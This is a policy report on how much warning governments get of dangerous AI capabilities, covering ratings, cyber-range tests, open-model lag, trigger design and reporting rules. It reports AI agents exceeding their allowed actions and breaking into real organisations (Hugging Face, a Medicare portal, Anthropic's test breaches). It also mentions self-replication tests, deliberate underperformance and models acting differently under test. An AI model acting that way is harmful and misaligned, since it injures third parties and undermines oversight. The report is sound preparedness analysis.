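OpenAI rates the dangerous abilities of its models under its Preparedness Framework. On 5 February 2026, as a precaution, it treated a model as "High" for cyber risk for the first time (*GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, 2026). On 7 August it said it could not rule out that an unreleased model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the more serious "Critical" level, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026) and began releasing the model to selected organisations two days later.

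The two ratings were 208 days apart. A government department that started a year-long security programme on the day of the High rating would have been 57 per cent of the way through it when the Critical rating came. Waiting for OpenAI's August statement would have left it 27 days before the release began, and waiting for the confirmed rating would have left it two days.

These figures depend partly on OpenAI's judgement. OpenAI gave the High rating as a precaution, so the ability itself may have arrived later, in which case the model line took less than 208 days to get from one level to the next. OpenAI also limited the full hacking abilities to a small group of testers, and it says that the public version refuses advanced hacking requests, so the start of the release does not mark when the general public could use Astra for an attack.

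Independent evidence took longer. AISI's findings from one set of tests on Astra became public on 28 September. On 1 December, 89 days after the release began, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had taken over a simulated company network much better protected than the one in the spring tests. They succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

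Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several caveats. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, an important Windows protection was off, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than intended. AISI still regards the results as a minimum, because more money or human help could improve them.

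The UK cybersecurity test took five months to design, build and secure, and OpenAI's models solved it the first time AISI used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). If capabilities double every four months, they grow about 2.4-fold in five months, so a test designed to be hard for today's models may be easy for the models available when it is ready.

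### Incidents that officials heard about afterwards

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026. Hugging Face told the public about the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and only then moved to contain them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Detailed reports from OpenAI and METR followed on 26 August, 46 days after the attack began. METR counted about 700 agents that took part.

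In this case the victim warned the public four days before OpenAI knew it was responsible. A one-day deadline for reporting an incident after discovering it would therefore have begun on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. Faster reporting would not have helped much unless OpenAI had also noticed sooner what its agents were doing.

Among the cases with known dates, the longest delay was in Australia, where an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, on 18 June. The government heard about it 84 days later, on 10 September. LBC reports that the agent accessed private data, but the government said it knew of no access to personal medical records and had no evidence of a wider breach.

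The date on which OpenAI discovered the access matters more for policy than the 84-day total. If OpenAI discovered it in June, the company went most of that time without telling the government, and a reporting rule could have cut the delay. If OpenAI discovered it in September, the company's monitoring was at fault, and perhaps the portal's was too.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The earliest test took place in April, so the public learned of it 91 to 120 days later. Malicious software from one model ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September, and Google has also disclosed breaches during its own testing.

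Independent testers have had similar trouble. In a government-backed assessment in July, researchers found 19 instances of AI agents taking actions involving real people or organisations, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*. In the most serious, an agent tried and failed to attack an open-source software project. The researchers found no evidence of real harm.

Most official action came in the following weeks, too late to affect the incidents. In August the NCSC published guidance on constraining and shutting down AI agents. In early September the US senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, as Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026).

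### The intervals side by side

All the dates below are in 2026.

| Case | From | To | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Anthropic announces the model, 7 April | UK ministers write to businesses, 15 April | 8 |
| Mythos Preview | Anthropic announces the model, 7 April | AISI reports much better results for a newer version, 13 May | 36 |
| OpenAI ratings | First High rating, 5 February | First Critical rating, 1 September | 208 |
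| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI cannot rule out Critical, 7 August | Release begins, 3 September | 27 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Release begins, 3 September | AISI publishes its hardest test, 1 December | 89 |
| Hugging Face | Attack begins, 11 July | Hugging Face tells the public, 16 July | 5 |
| Hugging Face | Attack begins, 11 July | OpenAI links the attack to its agents, 20 July | 9 |
| Medicare portal | Agent gains access, 18 June | Australian government hears of it, 10 September | 84 |
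| Anthropic's tests | Earliest test involved, April | Anthropic tells the public, 30 July | 91–120 |

The rows can help readers find which stage was slow. After the Mythos announcement, officials needed only about a week to send out advice, but in the Medicare case almost three months passed before the government could begin to decide anything. Averaging the numbers would be meaningless, because some measure time to prepare and others measure time lost.

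The evidence is also limited because there are only a handful of cases. Nearly all concern hacking, where break-ins leave traces and tests have clear results. If a model helped someone design a pathogen, there might be no traces and no clear test result. Most of the dates also come from the companies involved, which have reasons to choose their words carefully.

The table includes only incidents that came to light, which probably makes the delays look shorter than they are. An incident that began after 12 September and stayed hidden as long as the Medicare one would still have been secret in early December 2026. Incidents that nobody ever discovers will never appear in the table. But the table may also be unfair to developers, because dramatic failures attract more attention than routine cases in which a company told a government promptly and nothing went wrong.

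### How long a frontier capability stays scarce

For most governments, the important date is when criminals can use a capability, which may be well after a company first has it. Researchers can roughly estimate that date using open-weight models. They take the best open model, find the earliest closed model that performed about as well, and count the months between them.

Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months in general ability. For hacking, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gave a longer lag of six to seven months in October. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the hacking lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The NCSC has since cited AISI's work as showing a lag of four to six months.

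Adding these lags to the dates of two closed models gives a rough forecast of when open models will be as good.

| Estimate of the lag | Equal to Mythos Preview (announced 7 April 2026) | Equal to GPT-6 Astra (release began 3 September 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general ability: 4 months | Early August 2026 | Early January 2027 |
| AISI, hacking: 4–7 months | Early August to early November 2026 | Early January to early April 2027 |
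| Epoch AI, hacking: 6–7 months | Early October to early November 2026 | Early March to early April 2027 |

The NCSC's forecast fits these dates. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, said in December that open models with Astra's hacking ability would probably appear during 2027. The earlier *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also fits. It found that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released 100 days after the Mythos announcement, was still well below the newest frontier models.

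Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's parameters within 11 days of the model's first release. Publication would make the model impossible to withdraw, so governments would have had at most 11 days to respond if the two institutes had found something alarming.

Open models can fall further behind in ability even as their lag in time shrinks. In the ministers' figures, capabilities used to double every eight months, so a lag of eight months left open models one doubling behind. Capabilities now double every four months, so a lag of five and a half months leaves them almost one and a half doublings behind. A hospital preparing for an attack cares about the lag in time, because it has to be ready for a given capability by a given date.

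Scarcity could end sooner than the lag suggests, because criminals can buy access to closed models from illegal resellers and a state might steal a model. Cost is also a weak barrier. Help Net Security reports that a typical successful run on AISI's hardest test cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

Scarcity could also last longer. An open model may match a closed one on tests without matching it in a real attack. The lag also depends on a few developers, many of them Chinese, continuing to release their best models openly. If they stopped, the old figures would no longer apply.

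### Can organisations repair their systems in time?

Four to seven months is not long enough for every organisation to install its software updates. The *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* by Verizon, an American telecommunications company, found that organisations took about 55 days after a fix became available to repair half of the serious flaws on a US government list of those that attackers already exploit. About 8 per cent remained open after a year.

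The Mythos case shows how tight the timetable can be. The ministers' letter came on day 8. If a company's board met 45 days later and its staff then needed 55 days to fix half the flaws, that work would finish on day 108. The shortest estimate of the lag is 122 days, so the company would have two weeks left and half of its flaws still unfixed.

The organisations slowest to fix flaws are the bigger worry. If 10,000 organisations shared a flaw and 8 per cent had not fixed it after a year, an attacker with an open model would still have 800 targets. Software that searches day and night could find most of them, which a human gang might never do.

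There was less time to respond to Astra. When the NCSC told organisations on 1 December to treat any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, 89 days of the estimated four-to-seven-month lag had already passed, leaving between 33 and 123 days. Organisations that had followed the April advice would have been much better placed than those hearing it for the first time.

Haigh advised fixing flaws "within hours, not days", but the halfway point in Verizon's figures was 55 days. Most organisations seem unlikely to meet his target soon, which is probably why he also recommended taking systems offline if nobody can update or monitor them. New Zealand's NCSC goes further and tells organisations to assume attackers will get in.

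The comparison could be off in either direction. Verizon's data are from before the current models, and AI may help defenders work faster. But the 55 days are counted only from when a fix exists. If an AI model discovers a flaw that nobody else knows about, its user can exploit it before the software's maker has started to write a fix. And some dangerous weaknesses, such as a leaked password, can't be fixed by installing an update.

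### The attacks of November 2026

Attacks reported in Britain that autumn give a first check on the estimate. On 24 November the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). Attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let an AI model plan an attack, run ordinary hacking tools and adjust when something fails. Security professionals built these frameworks to test their clients' defences, but criminals combined them with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to closed ones.

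The timing matches the forecast that open models would reach the level of Mythos Preview between August and November, but this may be a coincidence, because the attacks didn't require a model that good. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses under attack were new, and that the tools made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent but gave attackers no new abilities. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* lists default or leaked passwords and badly configured systems as the usual ways attackers get in.

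Simple attacks began when someone packaged existing models with tools that many criminals could run. The models were already good enough, so the lag behind the frontier did not show when these attacks would start. A planner who expected each new frontier model's capabilities to stay scarce for four to seven months would have prepared for sophisticated attacks and missed the start of the simple ones. Simple attacks also required a different defence, because faster updates do not protect against a leaked password. The NCSC said that good basic security could have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

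The most prominent case was the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions. The department detected it on Thursday 26 November and confirmed on Saturday that it was deliberate (Pylas, 2026, *U.K.'s biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by a cyberattack*). On Monday, four days after detection, Burnham told Parliament that the attackers had used AI tools. He also ordered an urgent investigation and a rapid review of defences across government. Payments continued as normal, and the department said it had no evidence that anyone had taken customers' data.

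The government has not said who was responsible for the attack or which AI tools they used, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. It is also unclear how much the AI mattered, since the attackers might have succeeded without it, only more slowly.

Burnham's claim of a sharp rise in AI-assisted attacks in November is also hard to check. The NCSC's latest annual figures cover the year to 31 August 2026, so they stop just before the rise began. In that year it received 1,831 reports of attacks, gave support in 337 cases and judged 80 to be nationally significant, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*. Later counts may be no easier to interpret. The NCSC says the present frameworks are noisy and easy to detect, but warns that future versions may be quieter. Recorded attacks could then fall while the real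 number grew.

The investigation into the pensions attack could therefore change how officials plan. If the attackers used a cheap open model and an old password, the department's basic security needs attention first. If they used something close to Astra, criminals or a hostile state had frontier-level help less than three months after Astra's release, and it is too optimistic to assume that such help will stay scarce for four months.

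## Choosing indicators and triggers

Officials who cannot count on a dangerous capability staying scarce have to notice it earlier. They can keep a watch list of indicators, observable things that bear on a risk. They can also give an indicator a trigger, a value at which someone takes an agreed action. For example, an indicator might be the share of attempts in which an AI model takes over a test network. If the health ministry has agreed to disconnect its oldest machines once that share reaches 30 per cent, then 30 per cent is the trigger.

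The approach comes from military intelligence, where analysts call it indications and warning. Cynthia Grabo, an American intelligence analyst, wrote its best-known handbook during the Cold War. An army must usually take certain steps before it attacks, such as moving fuel forward, so analysts list those steps in advance and watch for them.

James Wirtz describes the method as a way to warn that an opponent's posture has changed and that dangerous activity has become more likely. He says it fell out of fashion because leaders and the public came to expect predictions of who would act, where and when. A minister who asks for the date on which AI will become dangerous wants the same kind of prediction, which a watch list cannot provide.

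### Working back from a scenario

Planners start with a scenario and ask what must be true before it can happen. The table lists four conditions for the draft risk entry in which criminals use a freely available AI model to disable 40 organisations within days. The first warning time comes from the estimated lag between closed and open models, and the others are illustrative guesses.

| Condition | What officials could watch | Likely warning |
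|---|---|---|
| A closed model can carry out a whole attack | Tests on simulated networks | Four to seven months |
| A model that criminals can download can do the same | The same tests on each new open-weight model | Days or weeks |
| Ordinary criminals have tools that make the model easy to use | Criminal forums and captured software | Days or weeks |
| Many organisations are still vulnerable | Surveys of unfixed flaws and old passwords | None, but shows how bad an attack could be |

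In a training presentation on this kind of analysis, Jablonski (2019) ranks indicators partly by how early people can see them. The lowest of the five levels covers signs that appear less than a week before the event or during it. Indicators in the top two levels are usually the most valuable because they leave enough time to respond. If a hospital network needs three months to isolate its oldest machines, it has to begin when a closed model passes the test, because waiting for an open model to pass it would leave too little time.

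An early sign can be useless if it fits every scenario. Spending on data centres would rise before a wave of AI-assisted attacks, but also before a harmless boom in office software. *Indicators or Signposts of Change*, by mattdot, summarises an intelligence technique that uses two lists for each scenario to avoid this problem, one of signs that it is happening and one of signs that it is not. In the network example, a growing lag between open and closed models would be evidence against that scenario. Agreeing on the lists beforehand lets people argue about shared criteria instead of one another's judgement.

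The same exercise works for loss of control. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) imagined a company whose AI assistants had already made its research two to three times faster. The next generation made it ten times faster, and the company lost control after handing much of its research over to the AI. METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before resembles the early part of this scenario, though the two speeds don't measure quite the same thing. A planner could now watch for the next steps, such as AI completing important research without human help or passing tests of whether it can copy itself to other computers.

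### Five kinds of indicator

Most candidates for a watch list belong to one of five groups.

| Kind | Example | How early | How reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Computing power, spending | Often a year or more | Low: says little about which skills will appear |
| Measured capability | Success on a simulated attack | Usually months | Moderate: depends on the test |
| Use inside developers | Share of research tasks that AI completes | Possibly months before release | Moderate: companies choose what to count |
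| Spread to other actors | Open models catching up with closed ones | Weeks or months | Fairly high for open models, low for illegal access |
| Harm | Confirmed attacks or escapes | None for the first victim | High if investigators can establish AI's role |

Inputs such as computing power are relatively easy to observe because data centres are large and companies report their spending. But METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration at Anthropic. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) likewise attributed recent gains largely to better techniques rather than larger training runs. An official who watched only computing power could have missed both changes.

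AI use inside a developer is a more direct indicator of whether AI is speeding up its own development, but it can mislead. At OpenAI, the work done by AI agents rose from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day, according to the Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Yet on OpenAI's version of the Epoch index, its frontier models had improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. Use rose elevenfold, while progress was about a sixth faster. A planner who wants to know whether research is accelerating should give more weight to the rate of model improvement, and track agent use to see how far staff rely on agents.

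In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI argues that AI companies should have to track and report indicators of this kind. Without such a rule, or some other legal access to developers' data, a government that wants to track internal use has to rely on what each company decides to publish.

Indicators of harm are the ones officials already collect, and officials can look for them before a disaster. Experts at a forum described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) suggested watching for increased bioweapons activity as AI improves. They also wanted signposts based on what AI enables people to do, such as automating research, because scores on academic tests are a poor guide to strategic danger.

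### METR's task time horizon

The most widely quoted measure of AI capability is METR's task time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced. METR pays skilled people to complete tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. An AI model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the task length at which it would succeed half the time.

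A simplified version of the curve is

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*k*),

where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50 per cent time horizon and *k* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose *h* is 12 hours and *k* is 1. The model would succeed 80 per cent of the time on three-hour tasks, but 99 per cent of the time only on tasks of about seven minutes. The 12-hour figure matters for an attacker who can try again after failing. A hospital that wants to let AI run its network unsupervised should care more about the seven minutes.

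The measure describes how hard a task is for a person, though people often misread it as the time an AI can work alone. When AI agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people. The person used for comparison is a capable newcomer, such as a freelance contractor, and someone who knew the project well would need less time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains these points beside the chart.

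METR's time horizon measure works only while its test suite contains enough tasks that the best models fail. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR could no longer put a firm upper limit on its ability. METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the time horizon doubles every four months, that interval spans more than 14 months of progress. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

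When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to the chart in May 2026, it posted a notice that values above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. A government with a trigger at 40 hours could not have reliably told whether a model had reached it.

Even specialists have struggled to predict the results. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) says she forecast in January that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. She joined METR soon afterwards, and by early March, after seeing the estimate for Opus 4.6, she thought her forecasts for software were much too conservative.

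*METR Time Horizons* also describes a revision to the trend, in which the doubling time for recent models fell from METR's original estimate of seven months to about three and a half, raising yearly growth from 3.3-fold to roughly tenfold. In March METR corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements. Such a correction could move a model back across a threshold after officials had acted. METR also lacks the staff to test every model. In early September it listed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among those without a time horizon, so a trigger tied to the chart could fail to activate because nobody had run the test.

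Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are contrived and that METR timed a very small, biased sample of people. METR accepts part of this criticism. Its tasks have clear answers that a computer can check, and in follow-up work AI did substantially worse when people judged the whole result.

OpenAI's internal figures show how much the choice of tasks can matter. In October 2026 its agents succeeded on 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and on 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight. The task length at which they succeeded half the time was therefore under four hours. Using different tasks, METR estimated that length at 16 hours or more for Mythos Preview, an older model from another company. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam concludes from such data that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate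 what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is growing.

Naam's criticism matters most for scenarios about automated research or lost jobs, where the work is messy. A network attack has a clear goal, and an attacker can check whether it worked, so METR's tasks may be a better guide to the risk of such attacks. OpenAI's figures also have a weakness, because staff may give agents different tasks as the models improve.

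In November, Kinniment and colleagues at METR added much longer tasks to its tests, along with some that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that progress still looked exponential on tasks whose answers a computer could check, but that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. A planner worried about self-accelerating research would learn more from the first AI-designed evaluation that METR's staff want to use than from another doubling of the time horizon on coding tasks.

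METR is also trying a measure called the "expenditure horizon", the budget below which AI achieves a given improvement more cheaply than people do. The Decoder reports estimates ranging from $0 to $3,300 for the model-training contest where AI agents made only small gains. The measure provides a sliding scale instead of a pass or fail, but the estimates so far come from one narrow contest.

### Tests that wear out

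Other tests have stayed useful for even less time. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from more than 100 fields, the best score rose from about 5 per cent to about 25 per cent during 2025. Bengio and colleagues had to update their annual safety report early because such results were changing quickly.

Scores on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, rose faster. When its hardest tier appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of the problems. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning that it could no longer distinguish between strong models (QbitAI, *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, 2026). Epoch AI had earlier found errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems, so the 2025 and 2026 scores come from different versions of the test.

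Saturation also makes forecasting hard. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that nobody can predict how future models will score on tests that don't exist yet. Governments can reduce this problem by running the old and new tests on the same models for a while, as statisticians do when they link an old price index to a new one. To get this overlap, they have to fund the new test before the old one saturates.

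### Britain's trends report and cyber ranges

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* is closer to what a national planner needs, because the institute chose its tests with security in mind. It draws on tests of more than 30 systems and covers models released up to October 2025. The length of the hacking tasks that models could complete in half of their attempts grew from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. The institute estimated that this length was doubling at least every eight months.

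The institute warned readers not to treat the report as a forecast, and by April 2026 it had halved its estimate of the doubling time from eight months to four. A department that had planned on the earlier estimate would have expected 2.8-fold growth in a year, while the newer estimate implies eightfold growth.

The success rate on simplified tests of self-replication, in which a model tries to copy itself to other computers, rose from 5 per cent to 60 per cent between 2023 and 2025. The institute had no evidence of models trying this spontaneously. Test results and spontaneous attempts are separate indicators and can trigger different responses. A planner could respond to a higher success rate by commissioning more tests, but a confirmed spontaneous attempt would justify calling ministers.

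The institute tested Mythos Preview and Astra on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. These ranges are a better basis for triggers than hacking puzzles because they measure something close to the event that planners fear. But they quickly stop being useful, as the hardest one did on first use, and without defenders on the network, a model's success is weak evidence that it could break into well-guarded targets.

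A low score on any such test is weaker evidence than a high one, because it may reflect the testers' poor tools rather than the model's limits. On a public software test in late 2024, the same kind of model succeeded almost 40 per cent more often with good external tools than with basic ones. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, and some can deliberately underperform when told to. Officials should therefore be slow to stand down because of one low score.

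### What a trigger needs

In 2024 Holden Karnofsky, writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, made the best-known case for triggers, which he called "if-then commitments". Under such a commitment, if an AI model gains a specified capability, the developer must have specified protections in place or delay until it does. People who disagree about whether the capability will ever arrive can still agree on what to do if it does, and the commitment places little burden on developers until then.

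Wasil and colleagues recommend that governments, too, agree on "red-lines" or "triggers" that activate emergency plans. The main benefit is speed. Ministers who would normally take four months to choose a measure could choose it beforehand and act within days of a trigger being met. An agreed trigger also protects the official who raises the alarm from looking foolish.

An invented example shows what a usable trigger has to include.

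| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Threshold | An open-weight model takes over a named test network in at least 12 of 40 attempts |
| Measurement | AISI tests each major open model within five working days of release |
| Action | Hospitals block remote access to their oldest machines, and extra repair teams go on call |
| Decision-maker | The health ministry's head of cybersecurity, or a named deputy at night |
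| End | The measures lapse after 60 days unless the decision-maker renews them |

More attempts make it less likely that a model will reach the threshold by luck. If the threshold were 3 successes in 10, a model with a true success rate of only 20 per cent would reach it about a third of the time. If it were 12 in 40, which is the same proportion, the chance would fall to about 9 per cent. A typical successful run on AISI's hardest range costs a few hundred dollars, so the extra attempts are a cheap way to avoid a false alarm.

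### How triggers fail

Anthropic's policy shows how easily people can dispute a threshold. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company set its threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development. In August 2026 Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached the threshold.

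In November METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Cotra wrote, in a comment that Zvi quotes, that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold already. But METR attributed only about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. If officials counted only that share, the pace would be about 1.7 times the earlier rate, which is below the threshold. The same calculation at the top of the interval gives about 2.4 times, which is above it.

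The choice of baseline affects the answer too. According to Infobae, METR cautioned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later speed-up look larger. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised that the company would publish its own view of where it stood against the policy (statement in ETV Bharat). A government writing such a trigger would need to choose the baseline and the measure, and decide who judges whether the trigger has been met, before anyone had a result to defend.

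People can also revise the promised action when it becomes burdensome. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that under a rewritten policy, effective 24 February 2026, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company argued that stopping alone could make the world less safe if less careful developers carried on. The new policy puts more weight on published risk reports and safety roadmaps.

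That argument is reasonable, but competitors existed when Anthropic made the original pledge. The revision is good evidence that a voluntary trigger may not hold if acting on it would help a rival. Many government triggers are less exposed to this pressure. For example, no competitor gains when a hospital disconnects an old machine. But a government that had promised to halt its own military AI programme would face much the same pressure as Anthropic.

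The hardest failure to prevent is missing a danger that nobody listed. A trigger tied to the public release of a model would have missed the July attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents were still in a test. Adding every conceivable danger would make the list unmanageable. It is probably better to review the list after each surprise and to let a named official act even when no threshold has been crossed, as long as that official records the reasons.

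### The false-alarm problem

When an event is rare, many of the warnings from even a fairly accurate indicator are false. Suppose a serious event has a 5 per cent chance of happening in any year, and an indicator gives warning of 80 per cent of these events but also gives a warning in 10 per cent of the years without one. About 70 per cent of its warnings would be false.

Over 1,000 such years, there would be 50 events, and the indicator would catch 40 of them. It would also sound in 95 of the 950 quiet years. Of its 135 alarms, 40 would be right, or about 30 per cent. In general,

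chance that an alarm is right = *pc* ÷ (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*),

where *p* is the yearly chance of the event, *c* is the share of events the indicator catches and *f* is the share of quiet years in which it sounds.

Officials could wait until two such indicators both sound. If the two are independent, both would sound in 32 of the 50 events and in only 9.5 quiet years. About 77 per cent of alarms would then be right, but the share of missed events would rise from 20 to 36 per cent.

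| Rule | Alarms that are right | Events missed |
|---|---|---|
| One indicator sounds | 30% | 20% |
| Both of two independent indicators sound | 77% | 36% |
| Either of two independent indicators sounds | 21% | 4% |
| Both sound, but half the time one merely repeats the other | 41% | 28% |

The last row is a warning for AI planners. Two tests of the same model by the same institute may share a mistake, and two news reports may come from the same company statement. A test result and a tool captured from criminals are more likely to be independent of each other.

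The share of alarms that are right also depends on the yearly chance, which experts dispute. If that chance were 1 per cent, only about 7 per cent of the single indicator's alarms would be right, compared with two-thirds if it were 20 per cent. A long watch list also produces more false alarms. With ten independent indicators of this quality, at least one would sound in about 65 per cent of quiet years.

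Nobody yet knows how often any AI indicator would catch a serious event or give a false alarm, because there have been few serious events. Officials can start by checking which of the 2026 incidents their list of indicators would have caught, and how often it would have triggered an alert in months when nothing happened.

How sure officials need to be depends on the measure they are considering. After one indicator is triggered, a measure is worth taking if, in a real event, it would prevent damage worth at least 3.4 times its cost. After both are triggered, 1.3 times is enough. Putting extra repair teams on call for £2 million after one indicator would have to prevent about £7 million of damage, which is plausible for even one badly hit hospital group. Taking a national payments system offline at a cost of £500 million would have to prevent about £1.7 billion of damage after one indicator,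 or £650 million after both. Officials can also limit the cost of a false alarm by choosing measures they can reverse within a day.

Governments can therefore take cheap, reversible actions on weak signals, but need strong signals for costly ones. The same two indicators can guide both kinds of action. If the repair teams went on call whenever either indicator gave a warning, this would happen about once every four years, cost an average of roughly £460,000 a year, and leave the teams absent for only 4 per cent of events. The payments system would go offline only when both indicators gave a warning, about once every 24 years.

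## Getting information from AI developers

Several of the most useful indicators, such as an unreleased model's test results or the share of research that AI carries out, exist only inside AI companies. Company staff usually see a new capability first, and they may use the model internally for months before anyone outside can test it. Officials who want this information sooner can require companies to report it, make agreements with companies to share it, or listen to people who work there.

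A company may have good reasons to tell the government what its AI models can do. If a model can find flaws in banking software, an early warning may get them fixed before criminals have a similar model. But test results can help a competitor, and an email that calls a model dangerous can become evidence in a lawsuit. Even a company that cares about safety may wait for its lawyers to approve the wording. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) made reporting compulsory partly because some developers' voluntary reporting was not consistent or complete enough to protect the public.

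### Notice before harm

The European Union's AI Act can give officials the earliest notice. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model passes that threshold, or after learning that it will. Companies plan large training runs well in advance, so the notice can arrive before training ends. But officials learn only that a large model is coming, not what it will be able to do. The Act is also written for models that companies place on the EU market, so it may not apply to one that a company uses only internally.

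Companies can show that they comply with the Act by signing a code of practice. Those that sign its safety chapter also send the Commission's AI Office a report on the risks of each model the chapter covers, normally before release. The Act also has a route that does not depend on the company. A scientific panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The Commission can then demand documents or test the model itself. This route works best after release, because the panel may not know about a model before then.

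California's law, SB 53, directly addresses internal deployment. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the European threshold. If a developer of such a model has yearly revenue above $500 million, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

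Companies' summaries of their internal risk assessments are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses. A company that sends one on 1 April and finds the next day that its newest model can attack power stations could wait until 1 July to report this. A company that has made no assessment has nothing to summarise, although it must publish its plan for assessing internal risks and follow it.

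New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has nearly the same rule. One useful difference is that, under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, a company that wants a different schedule needs the state's agreement. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same date and also requires developers to submit catastrophic risk assessments to state officials, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026).

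| Who sends notice | What officials get | Recipient | When | Does it cover unreleased models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers under the EU AI Act | Notice that a model meets the systemic-risk threshold | European Commission | Within two weeks | Yes, if the model is meant for the EU market |
| Signatories of the EU code's safety chapter | Report on the model's risks | AI Office | Normally before release | Mostly just before release |
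| Large developers under California's SB 53 | Summary of risks from internal use | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on the company's own schedule | Yes |
| Large developers under New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Summary of risks from internal use | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Every three months, or on an agreed schedule | Yes |
| Volunteers under the 2026 US executive order | Access to the model | Federal agencies | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get it | Yes |

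None of these rules requires a company to alert the government on the day it discovers a dangerous capability. The closest requirement in US state law is the 24-hour report, which applies only after something has gone wrong.

### Reports after an incident

After an incident, the deadlines are much shorter.

| Rule | Usual deadline | Deadline for urgent or particular cases | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
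| EU AI Act | "Without undue delay" | None | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU code of practice | 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 10 days for a death, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | AI Office |
| California | 15 days | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; in urgent cases, a suitable authority such as the police |
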